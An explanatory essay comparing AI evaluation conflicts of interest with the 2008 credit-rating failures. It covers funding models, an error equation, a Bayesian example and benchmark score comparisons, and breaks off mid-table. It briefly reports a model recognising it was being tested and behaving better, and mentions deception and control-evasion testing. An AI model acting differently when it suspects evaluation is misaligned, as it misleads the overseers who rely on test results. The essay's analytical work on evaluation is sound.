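# Telling conflicts of interest from honest error in AI evaluations

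## Who tests AI models, who pays for it, and how a test can fail

An AI evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence model can do, how it behaves, or what harm it could help people cause. The developer (the company that built the model) runs many of these tests and reports them at release in a document called a system card. Outside organizations run others. Customers use the results to choose between products, and developers and governments use them to judge whether a model is safe to release.

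A result that is wrong in the developer's favour has two broad explanations. One is a conflict of interest, where the evaluator's interest in pleasing the developer shifted the result, whether or not anyone intended it. The other is honest error, where noise or a poor method produced the wrong result and would have done so whoever had paid. An outsider who sees only the result usually can't tell which happened. Economists had the same difficulty after 2008, when bonds with the highest credit ratings collapsed, and the signs they looked for are a reasonable place to start with AI.

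### What an evaluation measures

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. FrontierMath, for example, tests capability with a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI developed with OpenAI. A model's score is the share of problems it solves, and a high score is good publicity.

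In a danger test, a high score is a bad result. In September 2026 the evaluation firm Apollo Research reported that it had tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage over three days. It used six red-team environments, which are simulated situations that give a model the chance to misbehave, and on two of the days it could also read the model's written reasoning. Other danger tests measure what a model knows. The data company Scale AI released DualChem in October 2026 with the US government's AI testing centre to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

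Both kinds of test depend on the harness, the software and settings through which the model takes the test. OpenAI warns in its guidance for outside evaluators that a standardized harness can understate a capability if it lacks features that help the model with the task. An understated score in mathematics hurts the developer's reputation, while an understated score on a weapons test makes the model look safer than it is. Leniency, the amount by which a result favours the developer, therefore has to be worked out separately for each test.

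A test can also mislead when nobody is biased, because models can recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned more often that it might be under evaluation, at one point greeting the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo therefore lowered its confidence in the improvement.

An evaluation has failed when people relied on its result and someone later shows that the result was wrong. For example, a developer might release a model after an evaluation finds that it gives no useful help with a dangerous chemical process, only for an outside group to get such help from the same model six months later with a better harness. A wrong result that nobody acted on is also a mistake, but a much less serious one.

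### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

Most of the evaluations the public sees come from developers' own staff. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* puts the share at 68% of the evaluations in 75 system cards. These teams have the best access to the model, and they are paid by the company whose product they evaluate.

Firms hired to evaluate AI models are the closest thing in AI to rating agencies. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the firm generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. These rules address the crudest conflicts, but the firm still has the ordinary wish to be hired again.

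In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell monitoring tools for AI agents. Its first intended customers were companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. A developer could therefore buy both evaluations and monitoring tools from Apollo. Philanthropy still pays for part of the firm's governance work and research.

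METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, states on its website that it "does not accept compensation for any of this work". Donations from foundations and individuals, along with a small contract with the European AI Office, pay for nearly everything. METR cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which is a stricter rule than it once had. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts within limits and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

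METR does take access from developers, including what it describes as "significant free tokens", the units companies use to measure and charge for use of their models. Of the 15 model evaluation reports on its site, METR marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish model weights for anyone to download. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release.

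METR was unusually frank in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote that its need for good relations with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. Any company could drop out silently before approving the use of its private information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is direct testimony that an evaluator can feel pressure without receiving a fee.

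Some non-profits mix the two arrangements. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, as well as contracts with OpenAI for work on FrontierMath and with Google DeepMind and xAI for model evaluations. Epoch asks for full editorial independence and aims to charge at least what industry consultants do. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. "Paid" and "unpaid" are therefore best applied to the relationship between one evaluator and one developer. Epoch is a paid evaluator when it works under contract for Google DeepMind, but an unpaid one when it tests a model from a company that has never given it money.

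Government institutes are publicly funded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year. It tests leading models before release, on subjects including cyber attacks and models' ability to evade control. It too depends on "close collaborations with AI companies" for privileged access.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a unit of the standards agency NIST. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the three companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed agreements in 2024. Almeida's *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (2026) gives CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year as $10 million, but that figure comes from a grants-news site, not from NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI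 security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorize its funding.

The centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), now has a different independence problem. An evaluator that takes nothing from developers can still have a political superior who cares about its results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

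The last group is leaderboard companies, which rank models in public, usually at no charge to readers. Some earn their money by selling data or private evaluations to the developers whose models they rank. The company behind the ranking long known as LMArena, which scores models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, began selling evaluation services in 2025. Its position is awkward because the firms with the most interest in the ranking are also natural customers.

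### The credit ratings of 2008

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how safe it is. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the ratings business in the 2000s. S&P and Fitch graded bonds by the probability of default. Moody's used expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of the investment lost in a default. To earn Moody's top grade, Aaa (AAA at the other two), a bond had to have an expected loss over five years of less than 0.0016%, or $16 on $1 million. These figures come from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report for the official US inquiry.

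US rules required banks to hold five times as much capital against mortgage securities rated BBB as against those rated AAA. Many pension funds relied on the ratings because they lacked the staff or the data to check the securities themselves. Until the 1970s, investors paid the rating agencies through subscriptions. The industry then moved to issuer-pays, in which the seller of the bond chooses the agency and pays for the rating.

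The worst losses came from collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of debts sold in slices called tranches. The junior tranche loses money first and the senior tranche last, so the senior tranche can be safer than the debts in the pool. How much safer depends on whether those debts tend to default together.

The Commission's staff illustrate this with a pool of two $1 bonds, each with a one-half chance of default. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they always coincide, it is 0.5, and the senior tranche is as risky as a single bond. For a correlation ρ between the defaults, the chance is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. The assumed correlation matters far more in larger pools. With ten such bonds and a tranche that fails only if all ten default, the chance of failure is 1 in 1,024 if the defaults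 are independent and 1 in 2 if they always coincide.

Banks filled many CDOs with the riskier tranches of mortgage bonds. In the staff's typical example, 76% of a CDO backed by BBB mortgage bonds was rated AAA. Then house prices fell across the country. By the end of 2008, Moody's had downgraded more than 90% of the Aaa CDO tranches from 2006. Over 80% of them ultimately missed promised principal payments, compared with just under 10% of the Aaa tranches of ordinary mortgage bonds from 2006.

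One account of this disaster is that the agencies bent to their clients. The issuer paid, and an issuer who disliked one agency's answer could try another, a practice known as rating shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for traces of it in 30,499 tranches. After adjusting for the year and type of security, they found that tranches with only one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to suffer a downgrade by January 2008, and 13.8 points more likely among those that began as AAA. (The raw downgrade rates run the other way, so the finding leans on the adjustment.)

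S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at Wachovia called this "outdated and implausible" in 2005 and thought it explained S&P's large market share. A client's threat to drop one of two agencies could be enough to push both towards lenient standards. Moody's kept giving Aaa ratings to billions of dollars of new securities after its mass downgrades of July 2007.

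The rival explanation is that the agencies made the same mistake as almost everyone else. National house prices had not fallen since the Great Depression, and models built on data from the decades since then greatly underestimated how connected mortgage defaults in different places would be. The best evidence for this view is that sophisticated banks, which had every reason to avoid bonds they knew to be bad, lost money on them. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on CDOs of this kind, and Merrill Lynch wrote down $26.1 billion. The insurer AIG used its own models to decide how much CDO risk to accept, and it wrote down $33.2 billion. More than 80% of the tranches that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied had two or three ratings, which leaves less room for ratings shopping, and the agencies mostly agreed with one another.

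"Almost everyone" overstates it. Two credit-risk specialists, van Deventer and Imai, warned in 2003 that the usual models ignored shared economic shocks, and in October 2006 a sister company of Moody's rating business forecast a national fall in house prices. The agencies' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because competition for the same clients could have lowered standards at all of them.

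Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that honest error and ratings shopping can occur together. If an honest error makes one agency's model lenient and issuers know it, they will take their business to that agency. They conclude that shopping may have played a part in the collapse, but that it is unclear whether it was the cause, given how many tranches had several ratings.

### Why the diagnosis matters

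If clients' money biased the ratings, the remedy is to change who pays or who chooses the rater. That would not correct a mistake the agencies shared, because a publicly funded agency with the same model of house prices would have issued much the same AAA ratings. Correcting a shared mistake takes better measurement, with data from a longer period, harsher scenarios, and more doubt about assumed correlations.

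The choice in AI is similar. If a model can recognise a test, a government institute may get the same falsely reassuring result from it as a hired firm, and moving the work to the institute would not fix the test. Research on better harnesses does little good if the evaluator still chooses among them with the next contract in mind. Money spent on the wrong remedy leaves the failure in place and may make the public more confident in the evaluation.

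## What each explanation predicts

Across many results, errors caused by a conflict of interest should vary with who pays for the evaluation, while errors caused by a poor method should vary with what is being tested and be much the same whoever runs the test.

Economists who studied the 2008 credit ratings looked for four signs of either conflicts of interest or honest error. They asked whether paid agencies were more lenient than unpaid ones, whether agencies departed from their stated methods, whether they were more lenient with clients who gave them more business, and whether their errors were worse on new kinds of securities than on familiar ones.

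### The error equation

A simple equation shows how the four signs are related:

reported result = truth + method error + (bias × funding) + noise

or, in symbols, R = T + M + bF + e. Every result is in points, scored so that a higher number is better for the developer. On a mathematics test, R is the share of problems the model solved. On a hacking test, it is the share of attacks the model failed to carry out.

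- T is the truth, the score the model would get under the conditions that matter for the decision. For a danger test, that usually means in the hands of a determined person with good tools.
- M is the average amount by which the usual methods for that kind of test miss the truth, whoever uses them. It can be positive or negative.
- F is the money the evaluator gets from the developer, and b is the number of points by which each unit of money shifts the result. If funding has no effect, b is zero.
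- e is noise, the luck of a particular test, such as which questions came up. Over many results it averages to zero.

Leniency is R − T, which equals M + bF + e. The conflict of interest contributes bF, and honest error contributes M + e. Treating the conflict as purely financial is a simplification, because a developer's own staff have their jobs at stake, and METR's account of its need for good relations shows that access can matter too. Ideally F would cover all these interests, but money is the easiest for outsiders to measure.

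Suppose a paid evaluator reports that a model failed 80% of the attacks in a hacking test, and later work shows that the true figure was 65%. The leniency is 15 points. The method might account for all of it (M = 15), the money might (bF = 15), or each of the three terms might contribute 5. With one equation and three unknowns, we can't identify the cause from a single lenient result.

A very large error does not point to a conflict, because method alone can move a score a long way. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two sets of scores for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model's best score was 62.7% in a standard harness, where it kept only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize publishes both because they measure different things. If two evaluators had each published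 one of them, an outsider might have suspected misconduct, even though the 37-point gap came entirely from the harness and its settings.

Averaging more results reduces noise. If noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 25 independent results has a standard error of 10/√25, or 2 points. Method error doesn't shrink, because everyone who uses the method repeats the error. So if one paid evaluator produces 25 lenient results in a row, bad luck is very unlikely to be the cause, but a bad method could be. Separating M from bF requires results in which one changes and the other stays the same.

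### What each sign estimates

Comparing a paid evaluator with an unpaid one does this by subtraction. If both test the same version of a model with the same kind of method, T and M appear in both results and cancel:

(T + M + bF + e₁) − (T + M + e₂) = bF + (e₁ − e₂)

The remaining difference is the effect of the money plus some noise. If the two evaluators use different harnesses, it also includes a difference in method error, which the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest could easily be much larger than any plausible bias.

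Departures from a stated method can be measured by subtraction within a single evaluator's work. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the share of each CDO that an agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own risk model supported. The truth and the model's errors affect both figures, so the difference is whatever the agency added after running the model. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model was any good. If the agency assumed too little correlation between mortgage defaults, the mistake is in both figures and cancels out, so Griffin and Tang say they do not rule out model error. The difference isn't automatically bF either, since an experienced analyst may have good reasons to overrule a crude model. It helps to check whether the departures made the ratings more or less accurate.

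On a graph of leniency against funding, the slope of the line estimates b. A method error common to all the results moves the line up or down without changing its slope. But this estimate can be misleading if M is related to F. For example, if the biggest clients also bring the most unusual new products, leniency will rise with funding even when nobody is biased.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, reduced this problem by using differences in how issuers split their business between agencies. For example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more securitization business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same. These differences let them control for anything constant about an issuer, such as its reputation, along with many measures of credit risk. Their method detects only relative favours, so it would miss generosity that an agency showed equally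 to every client, large or small.

Comparing new subjects with familiar ones mainly tests M, the effect of immature methods. Methods should improve with practice, so on a well-understood subject M should be close to zero and leniency should be roughly bF + e. If results on that subject still favour the paying client, immature methods are a poor explanation.

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) applied this reasoning to corporate loans. Rating agencies had blamed their inaccurate ratings of securitized products on the products' complexity. Herpfer and Maturana chose a simpler and older market, in which a loan's interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, so a downgrade can raise costs for the borrower, who is the agency's client. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points less likely,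 a fall of 26% from the average.

Herpfer and Maturana then went through the innocent explanations. Many of their tests followed the same loan over time, so the result didn't depend on which firms had chosen such loans. It held after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected firms could hardly hide their bad news. It also held for borrowers at every initial rating, not only those about to lose their investment-grade status. Herpfer and Maturana concede that each test alone could have another explanation, but they think it improbable that one explanation would fit them all. This argument for relying on a pattern when no single result is enough is good as long as the tests could have failed for different reasons. It is much weaker if a single overlooked factor could have produced several of the results.

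These predictions assume that the public sees every result. If a client can collect several honest ratings and publish only the most favorable, the noise in the published ratings no longer averages to zero. This selection can make published ratings too lenient even if no evaluator favored the client.

### Leniency in two directions

Bond issuers always wanted a high rating, but AI developers usually want high scores on capability tests and low scores on danger tests, because a high danger score can delay a release or force them to add expensive safeguards. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their safety tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch instead of looking for as many failures as possible. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, but the bias it describes is in the direction one would expect.

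As a result, a crude method that lowers every score works against the developer on one kind of test and in its favour on the other. A common example is a cap on the tokens a model may use for each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. On AISI's own hacking tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. A tight cap therefore understates both abilities, but only the lower software engineering score is unwelcome to the developer.

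Such a token cap can start as a sensible way to save compute. According to the AI Security Institute, models used to get stuck so early in hacking tests that extra tokens rarely changed the results. That seems to have changed in late 2025. The error caused by the cap grew because the models improved while the test stayed the same.

Comparing the two kinds of test gives a rough way to separate the causes. Let h be the number of points by which a crude method lowers every raw score, and let c be the number of points by which a conflict moves each score in the direction the developer wants. Then:

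- leniency on the capability test = c − h
- leniency on the danger test = c + h

The average of the two leniencies is c, and half the difference between them is h. Say a developer reports a coding score 10 points below the truth (a leniency of −10) and a hacking score 20 points below it (a leniency of +20). Then c is 5 and h is 15, so the crude method accounts for most of the error. If the coding score had instead been 10 points too high, c would be 15 and h only 5. A method that simply lowers scores can't easily explain errors that favour the developer on both tests.

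The calculation assumes that the method lowers both scores equally, which is often false. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so a budget cap that badly distorts hacking scores might not affect medical ones. Developers may also put more work into the harnesses their customers use every day, which would raise coding scores relative to danger scores even if no one was thinking about the safety case.

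Developers may also investigate disappointing results more thoroughly than pleasing ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company looked into a low score for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's diagnosis looks right, and ARC Prize now reports scores with both kinds of harness. A developer would be lenient if it searched less hard for faults in a harness that had produced a reassuringly low score on a danger test.

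There are some signs that developers do not always do so. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) points to a set of AI research tasks that developers use to test whether models are dangerous. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on part of this set, although METR had already measured 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

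Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, then recalculated the figure as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. That correction made the model look more dangerous, so it is some evidence for honest error. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, and they can't show how common the problem is. A commenter on the post suggested matching each danger test with a capability test of similar difficulty, which would make the comparison much easier.

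### When a frightening result is good publicity

These predictions depend on knowing which result the developer wanted, and a developer may want an alarming danger score because it can also advertise the model. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evidence of a cyber or biological risk implies an impressive ability, and that developers can promote such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a similar point about warnings of extinction. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a 100% score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, next to the model's results in mathematics and puzzle games.

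ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) connects the two companies' recent warnings with their planned stock market listings and their wish to influence how governments regulate AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Neither reply rules out a commercial motive, but such a motive wouldn't make the warnings false.

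The objection seriously weakens the comparison. If a developer wants both scores to be high, a conflict raises both by c while a crude method lowers both by h. Each raw score is then off by c − h, so the second test adds no information, and a bias towards impressive results looks the same as a better harness. A critic who can choose the motive after seeing the results can also call any error lenient, since a low danger score hides a risk and a high one helps sell the product.

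Which result a developer preferred depends on what the result would affect. If a score above a published threshold would have delayed a release, the developer probably wanted a low score, even if a high one might have helped its marketing. This preference can change over time. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped saying that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities and began to rely on safeguards against misuse. Once a developer has conceded the ability, a higher score on the biology test does it less harm, and it has more to gain from a lenient test of the safeguards. Anyone using the two directions of leniency should therefore write down which result the developer would have preferred, and why, before looking at the score.

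### A worked example

None of the signs is conclusive, so it helps to combine them using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is.

The first explanation is that funding noticeably shifted the results, on top of any honest error. The second is that there was only honest error. The starting odds between them are even. All the numbers below are invented.

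| Finding | Chance if there is a conflict | Chance if there is honest error alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid evaluators are more lenient than unpaid ones | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Departures from stated methods mostly favour the developer | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Leniency rises with funding | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Errors are mostly on new capabilities | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

The last finding is more likely under honest error, so its ratio is below 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 12. The odds are 12 to 1 in favour of a conflict, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

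By comparison, a single lenient result might have a 70% chance of appearing under a conflict of interest and a 60% chance under honest error alone. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.17, which raises the probability of a conflict only from 50% to 54%.

The 92% figure is too high if the findings overlap. Multiplying the ratios is valid only when, under each explanation, one finding doesn't make another more likely. The gap between paid and unpaid evaluators and the slope of leniency against funding will often fail this condition, because unpaid evaluators are also the data points at zero funding. One unusually harsh unpaid evaluator could create both the gap and the slope.

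Suppose that once the gap has appeared, the slope also appears 90% of the time under a conflict and 60% of the time under honest error alone. The slope then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, not 4. The new product is 3 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the probability of a conflict is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. The probability of honest error alone rises from 8% to 18%. Someone who began with odds of 4 to 1 against a conflict would end up at only 53%.

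In real evaluations, nobody knows these probabilities nearly this precisely. The calculation is still useful because people doing it have to say how surprising each finding would be if the evaluator were honest. For example, if it is unclear whether the developer wanted a low or a high danger score, the ratio for a low score should be close to 1.

### Why both causes can be true, and neither requires a villain

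M and bF add together in the equation, so finding one does not rule out the other. Griffin and Tang thought other causes were quite likely "jointly at work" with the ones they had measured in CDO ratings.

The two can also reinforce each other. An evaluator who wants to please a client has to overrule a method that gives a clear answer, but can simply interpret the evidence favourably when the method is vague. So b may be larger where methods are weak, and Efing and Hau did find larger favours for very complex deals. Errors on new capabilities got a ratio of only 0.5 in the example because honest error predicts them, but a conflict may also have most of its effect there.

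AI evaluation leaves plenty of room for sincere misjudgment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating leading models "nascent" and says that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against a list of good reporting practices. None of the reports fully described how testers drew out the model's abilities or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. An evaluator who never says what would count as a failure can sincerely regard almost any result as a pass.

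A sincere evaluator can still produce a biased result. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, "even without conscious intent". Forensic science had to develop safeguards for this reason.

Uneven checking alone can produce the effect. For example, honest errors might make half of a developer's results 10 points too high and the other half 10 points too low. If the developer's staff investigate only the low results and correct half of them, then half of all the results are still 10 points too high, a quarter are 10 points too low and a quarter are right. The average leniency is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 points. Nobody has falsified anything, but the evaluation is conflicted under the definition used here,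 because the results favour the developer as a result of what its staff wanted to see.

The question is whether the result would have been different if the evaluator had had no stake in it. The evaluator's intent is a separate matter and much harder to establish. Griffin and Tang note that US regulators went through more than two million emails from the rating agencies, and that the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing messages. Yet the changes that the agency Griffin and Tang studied made after running its model mostly favoured the issuers.

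*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) similarly says that widespread deliberate misconduct in AI benchmarking is hard or impossible to prove. Occasionally an insider settles the question. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

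## Comparing paid evaluators with unpaid ones

Insiders rarely speak as openly as LeCun did, so outsiders usually need a comparison. The most direct one is between a paid evaluator's results and an unpaid one's, but rival evaluators rarely use the same method, so a difference in their results could come from errors in method rather than from payment. One study of credit ratings addressed this problem by tracking one agency's ratings before and after a change in who paid it, and comparing them with a rival agency's.

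### Standard & Poor's starts charging issuers

Moody's switched from charging investors for bond ratings to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

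The calculation subtracts one difference from another:

effect = (S&P − Moody's, after July 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before July 1974)

If S&P's method was always stricter than Moody's, the strictness affects the gap between their ratings both before and after 1974, so it cancels when the two gaps are subtracted. A recession that lowered both agencies' ratings equally would cancel too. Anything that changed at only one agency around 1974 would not cancel. The new fees are the most obvious explanation, but a more optimistic new head of ratings at S&P would have produced the same pattern.

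The rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The saving is worthwhile for an issuer, but the bias is too small to explain by itself why so many CDO tranches rated Aaa defaulted.

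S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more reason to want a better rating. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because if S&P had become more lenient in general, its small customers should have benefited too.

Moody's is an imperfect benchmark, however, because it charged issuers throughout the period. The study shows that S&P's ratings rose to Moody's level, but not which level was right. If S&P had been too strict while investors were paying, the rise could have been a correction.

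*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014), a reply to the study, similarly argues that a company that hires a rating agency has a reason to share information it keeps from the public, so the agency's ratings may become better informed. Bonsall also compared ratings before and after the switches and found three results that fit this account. When issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about a company, its later profits tended to be higher. Disagreements between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings were associated with narrower gaps between the buying and selling prices of bonds, which usually means that traders are less worried about what others know. After agencies switched to issuer-pay, their ratings also became more accurate and more timely predictors of default, relative to the ratings of investor-paid agencies.

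Ratings raised only to flatter issuers would not predict profits, and they should be worse at predicting default. Bonsall's results are therefore good evidence that the issuers' contracts gave raters information as well as money. In the error equation, the switch changed M along with F, so not all of the rise in S&P's ratings can count as bias.

But an agency can learn a lot from a client and still inflate the rating. Suppose private information cuts an agency's typical error from ten points to five, while the wish to please adds two points to every rating. The ratings are then both more accurate and more lenient than before. Even the concentration in high-fee bonds doesn't rule out either explanation, because large issuers probably pay more and also have more information to share. A sharper test would be whether the high-fee bonds defaulted more often than other bonds with the same rating.

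### Agencies that investors pay

A few agencies still sell their ratings to investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared one of them, Rapid Ratings, with Moody's, which is paid by the companies it rates. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect the risk of default, even after adjusting for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often. Rapid Ratings also did better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest, so any better information Moody's got from its paying clients did not give it a more accurate ranking.

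Egan-Jones, the best-known investor-paid agency, works from public information. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. That suggests S&P could already have produced better ratings with its existing methods, although it may have learned from Egan-Jones's ratings. Either way, if an unpaid evaluator makes the paid one behave better, the gap between them will understate how lenient the paid evaluator is when nobody is checking.

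The result of a study that uses only one agency of each kind can also depend on which agencies it compares. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones separately with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient, and its accuracy was similar or lower. A researcher with only one of these comparisons might have blamed the issuer-pays model for Fitch's results or recommended it because of S&P's. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither payment model makes ratings stricter or more accurate.

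The gap can also change while the payment models stay the same. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) examined the years around the US regulatory reforms of 2002 to 2006. Before 2002, investor-paid ratings tended to change first and issuer-paid ratings followed. After 2002, that lead weakened and each kind of rating influenced the other. Something other than who paid, perhaps closer attention from regulators, evidently affects how the two kinds of agency compare.

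Investors, too, have a stake in a company's rating, since those who own its bonds (a long position) gain from a high rating and those who have bet against it (a short position) gain from a low one. Tang, Peytcheva and Li describe an experiment in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*. They gave graduate business students the output of a credit rating model and told them whether the agency's important client was long or short. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when the client was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and so more likely to notice it.

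Students are not professional analysts, but Egan-Jones, an investor-paid rating agency, faced the same temptation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the firm's staff knew some clients' holdings, and that in at least three instances the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. The firm had told the SEC that it was unaware of its clients' positions. An investor-paid agency's ratings are therefore not a neutral baseline, even though the agency takes no money from the issuer.

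### The missing comparison for CDOs

All these studies concern companies and their bonds. For CDOs, where the ratings failed worst, there seems to have been no unpaid rater to compare with.

Egan-Jones would have been the natural candidate. In July 2008 it told the SEC that it had 150 current ratings of issuers of asset-backed securities, the broad class that includes CDOs, and that it had rated such issuers since 1995. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), the firm had issued no such ratings before it applied. Egan-Jones settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC approved its registration for asset-backed securities in December 2008, after the collapse.

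So this sign could not show whether issuers' money had inflated the CDO ratings. The studies of corporate bonds make it plausible, since they suggest that issuers' money can influence ratings, but they provide little evidence of how much. CDO ratings may have been more biased than corporate ones because fewer outsiders could check them, but they were also harder to get right. The closest thing to an unpaid opinion came from companies with their own models, such as AIG, but AIG had business reasons for taking on the risk.

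### Developers' scores against outsiders' scores

AI has the opposite problem. Outsiders can test any public model, and developers and outsiders have reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark in hundreds of cases. But nearly all of this evidence compares developers with outsiders, not hired evaluators with unpaid ones. A developer's staff have more at stake than a hired firm and know the model much better, so the gap between their scores and an outsider's is a poor measure of how a fee affects an evaluator's scores.

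Epoch AI compared models' published scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
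| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
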